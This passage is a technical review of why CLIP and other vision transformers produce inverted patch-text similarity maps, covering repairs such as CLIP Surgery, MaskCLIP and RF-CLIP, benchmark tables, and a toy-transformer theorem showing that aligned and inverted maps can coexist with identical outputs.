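Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, drew similarity maps for two ResNets and three ViTs from the original CLIP release. They measured the mean score contrast (mSC), the average stretched score inside the object's outline minus the average outside it. It ranges from −100% to 100% and is negative when the background scores higher than the object. On the 1,449 validation images of VOC 2012, which have outlines for 20 kinds of object, all five encoders had negative scores, from −18.6% for the ViT-B/16 to −27.1% for the ResNet-50.

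In a follow-up, *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the same encoders on four datasets and got a negative mSC for all 20 combinations. They also describe a second fault, which they call noisy activations, where bright spots are scattered over places unrelated to the text. Very similar spots appear when the text is an empty string, so they can't depend much on the text.

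Others have found the same inversion. *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) used RefCOCO, a dataset in which each phrase picks out one object in a photograph, and ranked the 576 patch tokens of a ViT-L/14 by their similarity to the text. The tokens on the object were concentrated near the bottom of the ranking. Schaffer and colleagues report inverted maps for every contrastive image-text model they tested.

The papers by Li and colleagues also report mIoU, the overlap between map and object (shared area over combined area) averaged over classes. In the 2022 paper, the cut-off for each image is the one that gives the best overlap. Under this rule, the original CLIP's five encoders all score between 27.9% and 28.2%, a suspiciously narrow range, on ImageNet-S50, a set of 752 photographs with one outlined kind of object each. If a map is inverted, the best cut-off may be one that marks almost the whole photograph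 as the object, and the overlap is then about the share of the photograph that the object fills. The original CLIP's scores are therefore probably close to what a blank map would get.

### Pooling as the first suspect

Li and colleagues first checked whether poor features caused the inverted maps. They gave the image encoder the weights of DINO, whose attention follows objects much better, but in the example they show, the map was still inverted.

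They then froze CLIP and trained two new projection matrices, one for images and one for text, on CC3M. They compared three ways of pooling the patch tokens into a single image vector. Attention pooling gave an mSC of −13.9%, plain averaging gave −4.1%, and max pooling gave 16.7%. Max pooling takes the highest value of each channel (vector entry) over all patches, so a few distinctive patches can determine the result, whereas averaging uses every patch.

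They attribute this to average-like pooling, which shifts features between the object and the background, an effect they call semantic shift. For each of 512 channels, they marked the patch whose value was closest to the pooled value. With max pooling, this is the patch with the highest value, but with attention pooling it is often a different one. In photographs where the object covered between a quarter and three quarters of the area, the marked patches for the two pooling methods were on opposite sides of the object's outline in 248 channels on average.

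This count is weak evidence, because no feature moves. The patch closest to an average can be anywhere and has no special role in producing the average. If the second mark fell at random in a photograph half covered by the object, about 256 of the 512 channels would cross the outline, which is close to the reported count.

The pooling experiment is more informative because it shows that CLIP's frozen patch tokens hold enough information for an aligned map, and that how the final projection is trained can determine whether the map is inverted. But Li and colleagues didn't train CLIP itself with max pooling, so the experiment doesn't show that pooling caused the original inversion. Many ordinary image classifiers also average their features, yet their maps still highlight the object, and the paper doesn't explain why CLIP would be more sensitive to pooling.

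Their repaired model, ECLIP (Explainable CLIP), adds a mask to max pooling. During training, the attention map of a separate DINO network gives each patch a weight $A_j$, and channel $k$ of the image vector becomes

$$c_k = \max_j \; A_j\, F_{jk}$$

where $F_{jk}$ is entry $k$ of patch token $j$. The mask steers the new projections towards prominent objects and raised the mSC from 16.7% to 26.2%. It plays no part once training is over, when the map compares ordinary patch tokens with the text through the new matrices. CLIP's original matrices stay in place for recognition, so its accuracy doesn't change.

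RCLIP (Reversed CLIP) needs no training. It replaces every stretched score $\tilde{M}_j$ with $1 - \tilde{M}_j$, which turns a mostly inverted map into a mostly aligned one and flips the sign of the mSC.

### Misdirected attention and features that all classes share

In 2023, Li and colleagues instead attributed the problem to self-attention in CLIP's last layer, which they argue links regions with unrelated meanings. As evidence, they measured how much of the attention from the highest-scoring patch in the map fell on the object, and found that the share was usually low. But in an inverted map, that patch usually lies in the background, where attending to more background is not an error. The low share may therefore be only another sign that the map is inverted.

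A better argument for blaming attention comes from an older paper. Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, point out that training shapes only the one query that produces the image embedding. In a CLIP ResNet, the output of the pooling layer at position $j$ is, leaving out the split into heads,

$$o_j = \sum_i a_{ji}\, w_i$$

where $a_{ji}$ is an attention weight and $w_i$ is the value at position $i$ after the layer's final projection. The image embedding is the same kind of sum, with a query made from the average of all positions. The loss ignores the outputs for all other queries, yet those are the outputs that a similarity map displays.

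Every position therefore combines the same set of values. If the values on the dog match the word "dog" best, then, ignoring differences in vector length, a position on the dog can score below one on the lawn only if it gives more weight to positions whose values match poorly. In CLIP's ResNets, misdirected attention is then almost certainly part of the explanation. A ViT also adds each token's previous content and the output of an MLP, so its inversion could have other causes.

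Li and colleagues also suspected the MLPs. They compared each module's output at the class token with the text embedding of the correct label. For the last MLP, the average cosine similarity was only 0.12, well below the level for wrong labels. They concluded that the MLPs push the representation towards wrong answers. This conclusion is too strong, because a module can make a useful correction without its output resembling the answer. They also needed a special design to keep the model from collapsing when they left the MLPs out.

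They attribute the scattered bright spots to redundant features, which respond similarly whatever the class. CLIP has to recognise many kinds of things, so most of its features are irrelevant to any one word but still contribute to the similarity.

### CLIP Surgery

The repair in the 2023 paper, CLIP Surgery, uses only CLIP's trained weights but connects them differently. It replaces the usual attention with value-value attention, so that patches exchange information according to how similar their values are:

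$$\text{softmax}(s\,QK^\top)\,V \quad\longrightarrow\quad \text{softmax}(s\,VV^\top)\,V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $s$ is a scaling factor. A patch on the dog now takes most of its input from itself and from patches with similar values.

Changing the attention in several layers would upset the layers after them, so the original network runs as before and a second path collects the new outputs alongside it. If $x_i$ is the input to layer $i$ on the original path, the second path starts as $\hat{x}_7 = x_7$ and continues as

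$$\hat{x}_{i+1} = \hat{x}_i + A_i(x_i), \qquad i \ge 7$$

where $A_i$ is layer $i$'s value-value attention followed by its usual output projection. The second path skips the MLPs, and nothing flows back from it into the original network.

The last change subtracts what the classes have in common. Li and colleagues do this channel by channel, but once the channels are added up, it amounts to a change in the text embedding. For patch embedding $u_j$ and the embedding $v_c$ of class $c$, the new score is

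$$S_{jc} = u_j^\top (v_c - \bar{v})$$

where $\bar{v}$ is a weighted average of the embeddings of all the classes on the user's list, with more weight on those that fit the whole image. The map for "dog" now shows where the image is more like a dog than like the average label, so it can change when the user adds labels to the list. For a single text, the method subtracts the embedding of an empty string instead.

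The 2023 paper gives these scores for the ViT-B/16:

| Map | VOC 2012 mIoU | VOC 2012 mSC | COCO 2017 mIoU | COCO 2017 mSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 17.4% | −19.9% | 9.7% | −23.4% |
| RCLIP | 37.4% | 18.5% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
| ECLIP | 48.5% | 28.8% | 24.7% | 19.0% |
| CLIP Surgery | 55.8% | 41.6% | 35.2% | 35.4% |

The ResNet-50 improved by a similar amount, from 17.8% to 53.9% mIoU on VOC 2012. On COCO, which has more crowded scenes, reversing the map worked better than ECLIP's newly trained projections.

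Most of the improvement comes from changing the attention in the last layer. On PASCAL Context, another set of outlined scenes, that change alone raised the mSC from −16.7% to 29.1%, while the complete method reached 34.3%. Changing several layers without a second path gave an mSC of −7.7%. In a separate test, the subtraction added only about three points.

These scores have a weakness as tests of an explanation, because Li and colleagues draw maps only for labels of things that are in the photograph. If the photograph has only one prominent object, a map that marked that object regardless of the label could still score well.

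### Repairs for segmentation

Segmentation is a stricter test because it requires picking one label from the full set for every patch. Several groups have tried to make CLIP segment images without further training, mostly by changing its last layer.

Zhou, Loy and Dai started this line of work with MaskCLIP, which drops the queries and keys of the last attention layer so that each patch keeps only its own value. On PASCAL Context, this raised the mIoU from 9.0% to 21.7% for the ViT-B/16 and from 8.3% to 18.5% for the ResNet-50.

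Wang, Mei and Yuille (2023), in *SCLIP*, noticed that CLIP often identifies the right things in an image but swaps their locations. In a picture of a flamingo, it labelled the bird as water and the water as flamingo. Their repair compares queries with queries and keys with keys, then adds the two sets of attention weights. Bousselham, Petersen and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Everything*, combine query-query, key-key and value-value attention in a method called GEM. They show that this kind of attention acts as clustering. When they applied it repeatedly to 20 random vectors, the vectors formed groups, which became fewer and larger with more rounds.

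*ClearCLIP* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to a different part of the ViT, the residual connection, which carries each token's previous content past the attention step. Lan and colleagues separated the residual connection from the attention output in the last layer of a ViT-B/16 and tested both on segmenting COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO that also labels backgrounds such as grass and sky. The sum of the two scored 4.4%, the residual connection alone 0.01%, and the attention output alone 11.6%. A few channels with huge values dominate the residual connection in every patch, which makes the patches hard to tell apart by cosine similarity. Lan and colleagues remove this connection and the MLP from the last layer and use query-query or similar attention. They point out that adding two sets of attention weights, as SCLIP does, roughly doubles the attention output relative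 to the residual connection, which could account for some of SCLIP's gain.

Newer methods also modify earlier layers. *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhu, 2025) argues that repairs to the last layer inherit a bias towards the whole image from the layers before it. *Target Refocusing via Attention Redistribution for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes RF-CLIP, which finds "distraction" tokens that take up attention regardless of which patch is attending. It identifies them by unusually large values in eight channels and redirects much of their attention to likely objects. Smoothing these tokens over their neighbours raised the average score on four datasets from 32.9% to 34.0%, whereas smoothing ten random tokens lowered it to 31.6%. This control supports the paper's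 explanation more than a better final score would.

Their paper also compares the methods by average mIoU over eight segmentation benchmarks:

| Method | Main change | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 13.8% | 6.6% |
| MaskCLIP | Each patch keeps its own value | 27.9% | 14.5% |
| CLIP Surgery | Value-value attention on a second path | 37.2% | 35.9% |
| SCLIP | Query-query plus key-key attention | 38.2% | 29.5% |
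| ClearCLIP | No residual connection or MLP in the last layer | 38.1% | 36.5% |
| GEM | Three kinds of clustering attention combined | 39.3% | 33.8% |
| RF-CLIP | Attention redirected in every layer | 44.2% | 45.4% |

Refining the edges of the masks brings RF-CLIP to 45.5% and 46.5%. The best rival that borrows features from DINO averages 44.4% with the ViT-B/16. RF-CLIP still scores well below supervised networks, which are trained on labelled masks. Wang and colleagues put those networks at around 40% on ADE20K and COCO-Stuff, where RF-CLIP with the ViT-B/16 scores 20.4% and 26.3%.

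The approach is still in use. *Looking Beyond the Window* (2026) builds its segmentation on the values in CLIP's last layer, and *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) includes MaskCLIP's value-only path as a reference.

Each group identified a different cause, and each repair improved the scores. The causes may all contribute, but we can't tell from the gains how much each one does, because a repair can also work by compensating for a fault elsewhere.

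### What a repaired map can prove

MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery repair the map without changing CLIP's weights, so the frozen encoder must already represent roughly where the dog is. False negatives during training didn't erase this information, whatever else they did to the embedding. The inverted map also isn't evidence that the embedding is non-smooth, because the repairs remove the inversion without changing the image embedding or its pixel gradients.

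Zhou and colleagues have some evidence that CLIP's local features are fairly stable. When they added mild noise to the photographs, MaskCLIP's segmentation score on PASCAL Context fell from 21.7% to 19.6% with the ViT-B/16 and from 18.5% to 13.7% with the smaller ResNet-50. With the strongest noise, the scores fell to 6.8% and 2.1%, while a ViT trained on labelled masks dropped from 54.5% to 5.1%. Segmentation scores are a coarse measure and could hide rough gradients. But the ViT was steadier than the ResNet, and we would expect the opposite if the ViT architecture made local features fragile.

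CLIP Surgery's map may not show what CLIP used for its answer. The second path, which produces the map, has no influence on the image embedding, and CLIP still uses the original path for recognition. Li and colleagues criticise ECLIP and similar methods for failing to explain the original model, because they add trained layers. Their own method adds no new weights, but its map also comes from a computation that the original CLIP never performs.

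*SCLIP* replaced the trained query and key matrices in its repaired layer with a single random matrix. The mIoU on VOC 2012 was 57.1%, compared with 59.1% for the trained matrices and 18.8% for the original CLIP. Nearly all the improvement therefore comes from grouping similar patches, which works about as well with random weights as with trained ones. The clean outline in a repaired map depends heavily on this grouping, and CLIP's own last layer doesn't group patches this way.

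The inverted map is no better as a record of what CLIP used. CLIP never compares its patch tokens with a text, so the map doesn't support the 2022 paper's conclusion that CLIP "prefers" the background. *CLIP Tricks You* attributes the inversion to the patch tokens not being trained to match text. That explains why they might not match, but not why they are wrong so consistently.

Schaffer and colleagues question whether inverted maps need fixing at all. They prove that a toy transformer with one attention layer can implement the best possible classifier, with the same outputs, whether its map is aligned, inverted or shows nothing. Which map it has depends on a single number that scales its value matrix. For example, suppose that patches on a dog carry the direction for "dog" with a minus sign, and the value matrix reverses the sign on the way to the class token. The class token ends up with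 the correct sign, but comparing the patch tokens directly with the text gives an inverted map. An inverted map can therefore come from a network with nothing wrong with it, though the toy model doesn't establish which arrangement CLIP uses.

For CLIP's ResNets, a more faithful map is available from the formula for attention pooling. If $\tilde{u}$ is the image embedding before it is scaled to length one, and $a_i$ is the weight that the trained query gives to position $i$, then

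$$\tilde{u}^\top v = \sum_i a_i\, w_i^\top v$$

The terms of this sum are the actual contributions of the 49 positions to the score. MaskCLIP's map leaves out the attention weight $a_i$, so it can rank the positions differently. For example, a patch of lawn that gets 10% of the attention contributes five times as much as a dog's ear that gets 1%, even if the ear matches the word twice as well. Even these contributions don't fully explain the score, because earlier layers have already mixed information from a wide area of the image into each $w_i$.

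A similarity map can help another system without explaining CLIP's own score. *AnchorPrune* (2026) speeds up LLaVA-1.5 by passing only some of CLIP's patch tokens to the language model. Choosing the first of these tokens by reversed similarity instead of the raw scores raised one benchmark score from 74.2 to 85.3. The reversed map evidently finds patches that help the language model answer questions, but the language model reads the patch tokens directly, whereas CLIP's score depends only on the class token. *AnchorPrune* does not treat reversed similarity as a calibrated measure of relevance.

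A deletion test would be more direct. Researchers could blank out the patches that a repaired map ranks highest and measure how far the original CLIP's score drops, then compare that with the drop when the patches are chosen by the raw map or at random. Shi and colleagues used such a test on the patch scores of an ordinary classifier, but Li and colleagues, in both of their papers, judge their maps by the object's outline instead. By that standard, a map that marks the bird in a Waterbirds photograph would score well even if CLIP had based its answer on the water.

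## Whether the loss or the architecture decides if maps are inverted

Li and colleagues found inverted maps in both the ResNets and the ViTs of the original CLIP release. Their shared loss is an obvious possible cause, but these encoders were also trained on the same images and captions. Schaffer and colleagues measured the maps of 25 ViT classifiers and about 40 contrastive image-text models, trained hundreds of small networks on artificial images, and proved that a toy transformer can classify as well as possible with any kind of map.

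### Counting the images with aligned maps

For a contrastive model, they score each patch token by its cosine similarity with a sentence such as "a photo of a dog", as in an ordinary similarity map. A classifier has no text encoder, so they apply its final layer to each patch token as if it were the class token. The score is the logit for the correct category, which is the number the classifier would turn into a probability. If $O$ is the set of patches that lie mostly inside the object's outline, $B$ the set of all other patches and $s_j$ the score of patch $j$, the averages for one image are

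$$S_{\text{obj}} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{j \in O} s_j, \qquad S_{\text{bg}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} s_j$$

The measure for a whole model is the share of images in which the object wins:

$$A = \frac{\text{number of images with } S_{\text{obj}} > S_{\text{bg}}}{\text{number of images}}$$

They call a model aligned if $A$ is at least two thirds, inverted if $A$ is below one third, and unexplainable in between. Random scores would give an $A$ of about 50%.

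$A$ ignores the size of the difference, so a middling value can mean either that the maps are nearly flat or that some are clearly aligned and others clearly inverted. DINOv2-L with an added classification layer seems to be partly the second case. In its last layer, 63.5% of images have aligned maps, but animal photographs fall in the unexplainable range while other photographs are aligned. One layer earlier, the maps for animal photographs are inverted.

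### Classifiers with inverted maps

On PartImageNet++, a large set of photographs with outlined objects, 19 of the 25 classifiers were aligned, 2 were unexplainable and 4 were inverted. Ordinary small, base and large ViTs all scored between 97% and 99%. The exceptions are more informative, especially when compared with similar networks that behave normally.

| Classifier | Images with aligned maps | Accuracy on the same images |
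|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16, ImageNet only | 98.4% | 89.7% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 98.7% | 91.9% |
| ViT-B/16 with sharpness-aware minimization | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 with registers | 41.1% | 93.2% |

DeiT is a recipe for training ViTs on ImageNet alone. DeiT-S has the same architecture as the ViT-S in the first row, and both were trained on ImageNet's category labels, yet one's maps are almost always inverted and the other's are almost always aligned. DeiT-B is a larger model trained with the same recipe as DeiT-S, and its maps are aligned. Neither the architecture nor the use of labels can explain these differences. However, each row describes a single trained network, so chance in training could explain some of the differences.

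Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network toward weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. The two ViT-B networks also differ in other parts of their training, so this method may not have caused the inverted map. The result still conflicts with the expectation that smoother training gives better maps, although smoothness with respect to the weights is different from smoothness with respect to the pixels.

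None of the four inverted classifiers is unusually inaccurate for its size. Schaffer and colleagues also checked whether token length caused the inversion. When the logits are negative, a longer token gets a lower score than a shorter one pointing in the same direction. Replacing logits with cosine similarities barely changed the results. DeiT-S went from 1.4% to 1.3%, and the ViT-B with sharpness-aware minimization went from 6.4% to 8.4%, so the object patches do point further away from the correct category.

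Registers don't settle the question either. Adding them lowered $A$ for the large DINOv2 but raised it from 75.6% to 96.8% for the giant one.

These high scores can be reconciled with Shi and colleagues' finding that the best-scoring patch of a label-trained ViT falls inside the object's box in only 42.7% of images. They compared each patch with the class token, which contains much besides the category, while a logit measures only the direction that counts towards the correct category. They also looked only at the single highest-scoring patch, so a few background patches with very high scores can lower that percentage even when the background's average score is below the object's.

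### Changing the loss

Every contrastive model in the survey produced inverted maps. Schaffer and colleagues took most of their scores from the second-to-last layer, because the loss doesn't constrain the last layer's patch tokens. An ordinary similarity map uses the last layer, where the inversion is usually a little weaker.

| Contrastive model | Aligned maps, second-to-last layer | Aligned maps, last layer |
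|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 2.3% | 9.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2.0% | 14.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/32 | 22.5% | 14.6% |

The SigLIP row tests whether the form of CLIP's loss matters, because the sigmoid loss removes the competition between captions in a batch. Published SigLIP encoders have no class token, so Schaffer and colleagues trained one with a class token, using OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 and 400 million image-text pairs. It classified 57.5% of ImageNet images correctly without labelled examples, and its maps were also inverted.

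In the second-to-last layer, the SigLIP model scored 22.5%, which makes it less inverted than the others. An OpenCLIP model of the same size, trained on the same dataset for about as long, scored 5.7%. The loss could explain the difference, but Schaffer and colleagues also changed some optimiser settings and trained only one such model. In the last layer, the SigLIP model is no better than the original ViT-B/16. Competition between captions therefore doesn't cause the inversion, though it may strengthen it in earlier layers.

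The test does not rule out false negatives as a cause of the inversion, because the sigmoid loss still labels a second caption that fits the image as a mismatch. The inverted classifiers are better evidence against that cause, since DeiT-S learned from category labels, with no captions to mismatch, and its maps are more inverted than those of any of the CLIP models.

More data and longer training don't remove the inversion. Across 29 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, $A$ ranged from 2.0% to 13.8%. For the ViT-B/16, it fell from 13.8% with the least data and shortest training to 2.2% with the most. Schaffer and colleagues see a general trend towards stronger inversion with more data and training, but as the ViT-L/14 was trained longer on the smallest dataset, $A$ fell from 12.1% to 2.5% and then rose to 7.0%. In the last layer, those two ViT-B/16 models have nearly equal values of 16.5%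 and 15.2%.

### Changing the pooling

Li and colleagues suspected that CLIP's pooling inverts the maps, but they retrained only the final projections of an already trained model. Shi and colleagues trained an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 from scratch with different ways of combining the patch tokens into an image embedding, then measured how well the patch tokens could segment images from VOC.

| Pooling | ImageNet accuracy | VOC segmentation score |
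|---|---|---|
| Usual attention pooling | 55.8% | 10.7% |
| Highest value in each channel | 53.1% | 71.9% |
| Average of all 196 patches | 55.3% | 13.5% |
| Average of the 98 most stable patches per channel | 56.2% | 75.9% |

The last row shows Shi and colleagues' own method. It smooths each patch token across its channels and, for every channel, keeps the patches whose values change least relative to their size. They expect this to favour objects over backgrounds.

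All four rows use the same contrastive loss, so the loss alone does not force a ViT to have useless patch maps. Averaging all the patches uses the patch tokens directly but scores only 13.5%, so direct use is not enough to make them useful. The score improves when the network can leave some patches out of each channel. A segmentation score is not the same as $A$, but a network could hardly reach 72% or 76% if its patches usually matched the wrong things.

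The architecture matters in this experiment, but only through pooling, its last step. CLIP could change the pooling while keeping the rest of the ViT.

### Objects planted in noise

Real models differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, so Schaffer and colleagues made artificial data. Each image is 20 by 20 pixels of random noise, with an 8 by 8 object at a random position. The networks are 12-layer ViTs with patches of 2 by 2 pixels, which gives 100 patch tokens.

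The classifiers sort objects into 10 or 20 categories, and each object is a random sample around its category's typical pattern. The contrastive models use a vector of 16 numbers in place of a caption. The object and its vector are both noisy versions of the same hidden sample, so the network can match them. In both cases, the background contains no information about the object.

They varied how strong the object is compared with the background:

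$$\text{ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average variance of the object's pixels}}{\text{average variance of the background's pixels}}}$$

The object is hard to pick out when the ratio is 1. It stands out when the ratio is high or low, because it is then much stronger or much weaker than the noise. Training each setting with three random seeds produced 99 classifiers for each number of categories and 243 contrastive models, of which 232 learned the task.

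| Ratio of object to background | Most classifiers | Most contrastive models |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Aligned | Inverted |
| Near 1 | Unexplainable | Aligned |
| High | Inverted | Inverted |

Contrastive models range from those with aligned maps to those with inverted maps, with unexplainable models in between. The same patterns appeared in six-layer contrastive models and in classifiers whose categories varied in different ways.

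With the same loss and architecture, changing the data can therefore turn an inverted contrastive model into an aligned one, and an aligned classifier into an inverted one. Networks trained on the same task performed about equally well, so the inverted ones hadn't failed to learn.

Even the data don't fully determine whether a model is inverted. At a ratio of about 1.25, where most contrastive models are aligned, one of the three seeds in one setting gave an inverted model. At a ratio of 5, where most are inverted, one seed gave an aligned model. In another setting, the three seeds gave one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable model.

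These results are hard to apply to photographs. Real backgrounds are not independent noise, since dogs often appear on lawns and ducks on water, and nobody has worked out what ratio a photograph would correspond to. The experiments show that the data can determine whether a map is inverted, but they don't identify which feature of CLIP's data, if any, inverted its maps.

### One classifier with three kinds of map

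The theorem explains how the same answers can go with opposite maps. In the toy problem, an image is a row of $N$ numbers $z_1, \dots, z_N$. One number, at a random position, is the object, and the others are background noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. An object of category $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. The evidence that position $n$ holds an object of category $i$ is

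$$\ell_{i,n} = e^{(g_n^2 - h_{i,n}^2)/2}, \qquad g_n = \frac{z_n}{\sigma}, \qquad h_{i,n} = \frac{z_n - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $g_n$ and $h_{i,n}$ are the number's distances from the background mean and the category mean, each in standard deviations.

Apart from a constant factor, this is how many times likelier the number is as an object of that category than as background. The best possible classifier adds up the evidence over all positions, because the object could be anywhere. If category $i$ occurs with frequency $\pi_i$, its probability is

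$$p(i \mid z) = \frac{b_i T_i}{\sum_k b_k T_k}, \qquad T_i = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell_{i,n}, \qquad b_i = \frac{\pi_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A transformer with one attention layer can compute this exactly. With $K$ categories, the token for position $n$ is the list $(1, \ell_{1,n}, \dots, \ell_{K,n})$, and the class token starts as $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$. The queries and keys use only the first entry, which is 1 for every token, so each token attends equally to all $N+1$ tokens. The value matrix multiplies everything by $(N+1)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a number we can choose. The attention step therefore adds $\alpha$ times the sum of all the tokens to each one. Afterwards, the entry for category $i$ is

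$$\text{class token: } \alpha T_i, \qquad \text{patch } n: \; \ell_{i,n} + \alpha T_i$$

The final layer divides this entry by $\alpha$, takes the logarithm and adds $\log b_i$. The resulting scores are

$$\text{class token: } \log T_i + \log b_i, \qquad \text{patch } n: \; \log\left(\frac{\ell_{i,n}}{\alpha} + T_i\right) + \log b_i$$

The class token's score does not depend on $\alpha$, so changing $\alpha$ does not change the network's answer for any image. The patch scores do depend on $\alpha$. Suppose an image has four positions, the evidence for "dog" is 5 at the dog and 1 at each of the other three, and $b_i = 1$. The total evidence is then 8.

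| $\alpha$ | Class token | Dog patch | Background patch | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 2.56 | 2.20 | Aligned |
| −1 | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.95 | Inverted |
| 100 | 2.08 | 2.09 | 2.08 | Almost flat |

The theorem covers every positive $\alpha$ and every $\alpha$ of −1 or below. Between −1 and 0, the logarithm can be undefined. For example, $\alpha = -0.5$ would require taking the logarithm of −2 for the dog patch.

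The map is aligned or inverted only on average, since a background number can happen to look more like a dog than the dog does. To prove the general result, Schaffer and colleagues compare the object with one background position. Let $f$ be the probability density of the background, $L(x)$ the ratio of the object's density to it, and $D(x, y)$ the difference in score when the object has value $x$ and the background position has value $y$. Swapping the two values reverses the sign of $D$, and averaging over both orders gives an expected difference of

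$$\frac{1}{2} \iint f(x)\, f(y)\, \big(L(x) - L(y)\big)\, D(x, y)\; dx\, dy$$

for any given values at the other positions. A positive $\alpha$ gives the higher score to the value with the higher $L$, so the product inside the integral is never negative. A negative $\alpha$ reverses $D$ and with it the sign of the whole integral.

Real classifiers don't take a logarithm in their final layer. Removing it from the toy network loses only the exact probabilities. The predicted category and the order of the patches stay the same, and all three kinds of map remain possible. In this version, $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ also give weights of the same size, so a training penalty on large weights would not favour the aligned network over the inverted one.

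### Why a repair can still work

The weights of the toy network also show why repairing an inverted map can work. A patch's own evidence reaches its final token unchanged through the residual connection, but reaches the class token through the value matrix, which multiplies it by $\alpha$. The final layer then divides by $\alpha$, which undoes the multiplication in the class token but flips the sign of the evidence in the patch's token when $\alpha$ is negative.

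MaskCLIP's repair gives each patch only its own value and drops the residual connection. In the toy network, the entry for patch $n$ would then be $(N+1)\alpha\,\ell_{i,n}$, and the final layer would turn it into

$$\log \ell_{i,n} + \log(N+1) + \log b_i$$

This repaired map is aligned on average for every $\alpha$ and ranks the positions by how much they contributed to $T_i$, so it is the faithful map in the toy network. The result may not hold in CLIP, where many layers mix the patches before this step. But it offers a reason for the success of value-based repairs that doesn't require CLIP's attention to be faulty, since attention in the toy network is spread evenly over all positions whether or not the map is inverted.

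Inverted maps can also be useful without correction. Kang, Song and colleagues, in *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025), compared every patch with every word of a text and found low similarities between objects and the words that describe them. They left the maps unchanged and trained a small network to score them, relying on it to recognise the inverted patterns. *CLIP Tricks You* describes LiteLVLM, which favours the patches least similar to the text, along with some that matter most to the class token. When it passed only a third of all patches to a larger system, that system kept about 90% of its performance at outlining objects. However, Schaffer and colleagues found that about one in seven last-layer maps of the CLIP ViT-B/16 is already aligned, so reversing every map would make those worse. *AnchorPrune* also reverses the scores, but does not claim that CLIP's raw similarities are always inverted.

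### What the theorem leaves open

The toy network is far simpler than CLIP. It has one attention layer and takes one-dimensional images, and its tokens start with the evidence for every category, which is most of what a real vision network has to compute. It needs at least one more dimension than there are categories, while a ViT-B has 768 dimensions for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It is also a classifier, so the evidence about contrastive models comes from the experiments.

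The theorem shows that the three kinds of map are possible but doesn't predict which one a real network will have. DeiT-S looks something like the version with a negative $\alpha$. Its average logit for the correct category is −4.73 on the object and −0.57 on the background, as if the object patches encoded the correct category with a minus sign. The ViT-B trained with sharpness-aware minimization fits less well, since its averages are −10.07 on the object and −8.33 on the background.

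*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) provides evidence from trained ViTs that a token's decodable content can differ from its effect on the output. Its experiments used networks that count objects, and copied tokens from one image's computation into another's to see whether the count changed. Object tokens in the middle layers had a strong effect, although a simple classifier could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, the count was easy to recover from the object tokens, but they had no effect. If the network computes its answer from the class token alone, that lack of effect follows from the architecture. The middle-layer result is more informative, because a map made from those tokens would have missed information that the network was using.

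Schaffer and colleagues did not test explanations based on gradients, and leave them to future work. For the simple gradient in the toy network, the answer follows from the theorem. The derivative of the class token's score with respect to one number in the image is

$$\frac{\partial \log T_i}{\partial z_n} = \frac{\ell_{i,n}}{T_i}\cdot\frac{\partial \log \ell_{i,n}}{\partial z_n}$$

which does not contain $\alpha$. All three networks have exactly the same gradient map, as must any networks that give the same output for every input. An inverted similarity map therefore can't tell us whether a network's gradients are noisy, and cleaning up the gradients need not turn the map around.

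### The two causes and CLIP's consistency

If contrastive models were equally likely to have aligned or inverted maps, and each model were independent, the probability of all 40 being inverted would be about one in a trillion. The models aren't independent, because many share data and training recipes, but something in the usual way of training them clearly favours inversion.

*CLIP Tricks You* suggests two reasons for the inverted maps. The first is that CLIP's loss aligns only the class token with the text, so patches that get little attention from the class token receive a weak training signal. The paper argues that object patches are among them. The second is that the text encoder pays little attention to the object's description. In the last layer, the token that summarises the text gives 68% of its attention to a marker at the start and only 14% to the words that describe the object.

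Neither reason explains the whole pattern. Ordinary ViT classifiers also train only the class token, yet most are aligned. DeiT-S is inverted even though it has no text encoder. The paper's measurements also suggest that the cause is in the image encoder, because object patches had low similarity to CLIP's class token as well as to the text.

The experiments also don't support the two causes that Gong and colleagues name, the ViT and false negatives, as explanations of inversion. A ViT isn't enough to produce inversion, since 19 of the 25 classifiers were aligned, and it isn't necessary, since CLIP's ResNets are inverted too. False negatives aren't necessary either, since DeiT-S is inverted without them. They might still contribute in CLIP, but none of these experiments varied their number. Among real models, training on image-caption pairs predicts inverted maps much better than the architecture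 does. But it differs from training on labels in its images and targets as well as its loss, and the results on artificial data show that such differences can matter.

No reply to Schaffer and colleagues seems to have appeared since their paper came out in October 2026. Adding two experiments to their survey would help separate the remaining explanations. Retraining DeiT-S with several random seeds would show whether its inverted maps come from the training recipe or from chance. Training a ViT on one set of web images, once with captions and once with category labels, would show whether CLIP's maps are inverted because of what it learned to predict or because of the images it was trained on.

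## How far the result depends on the saliency method

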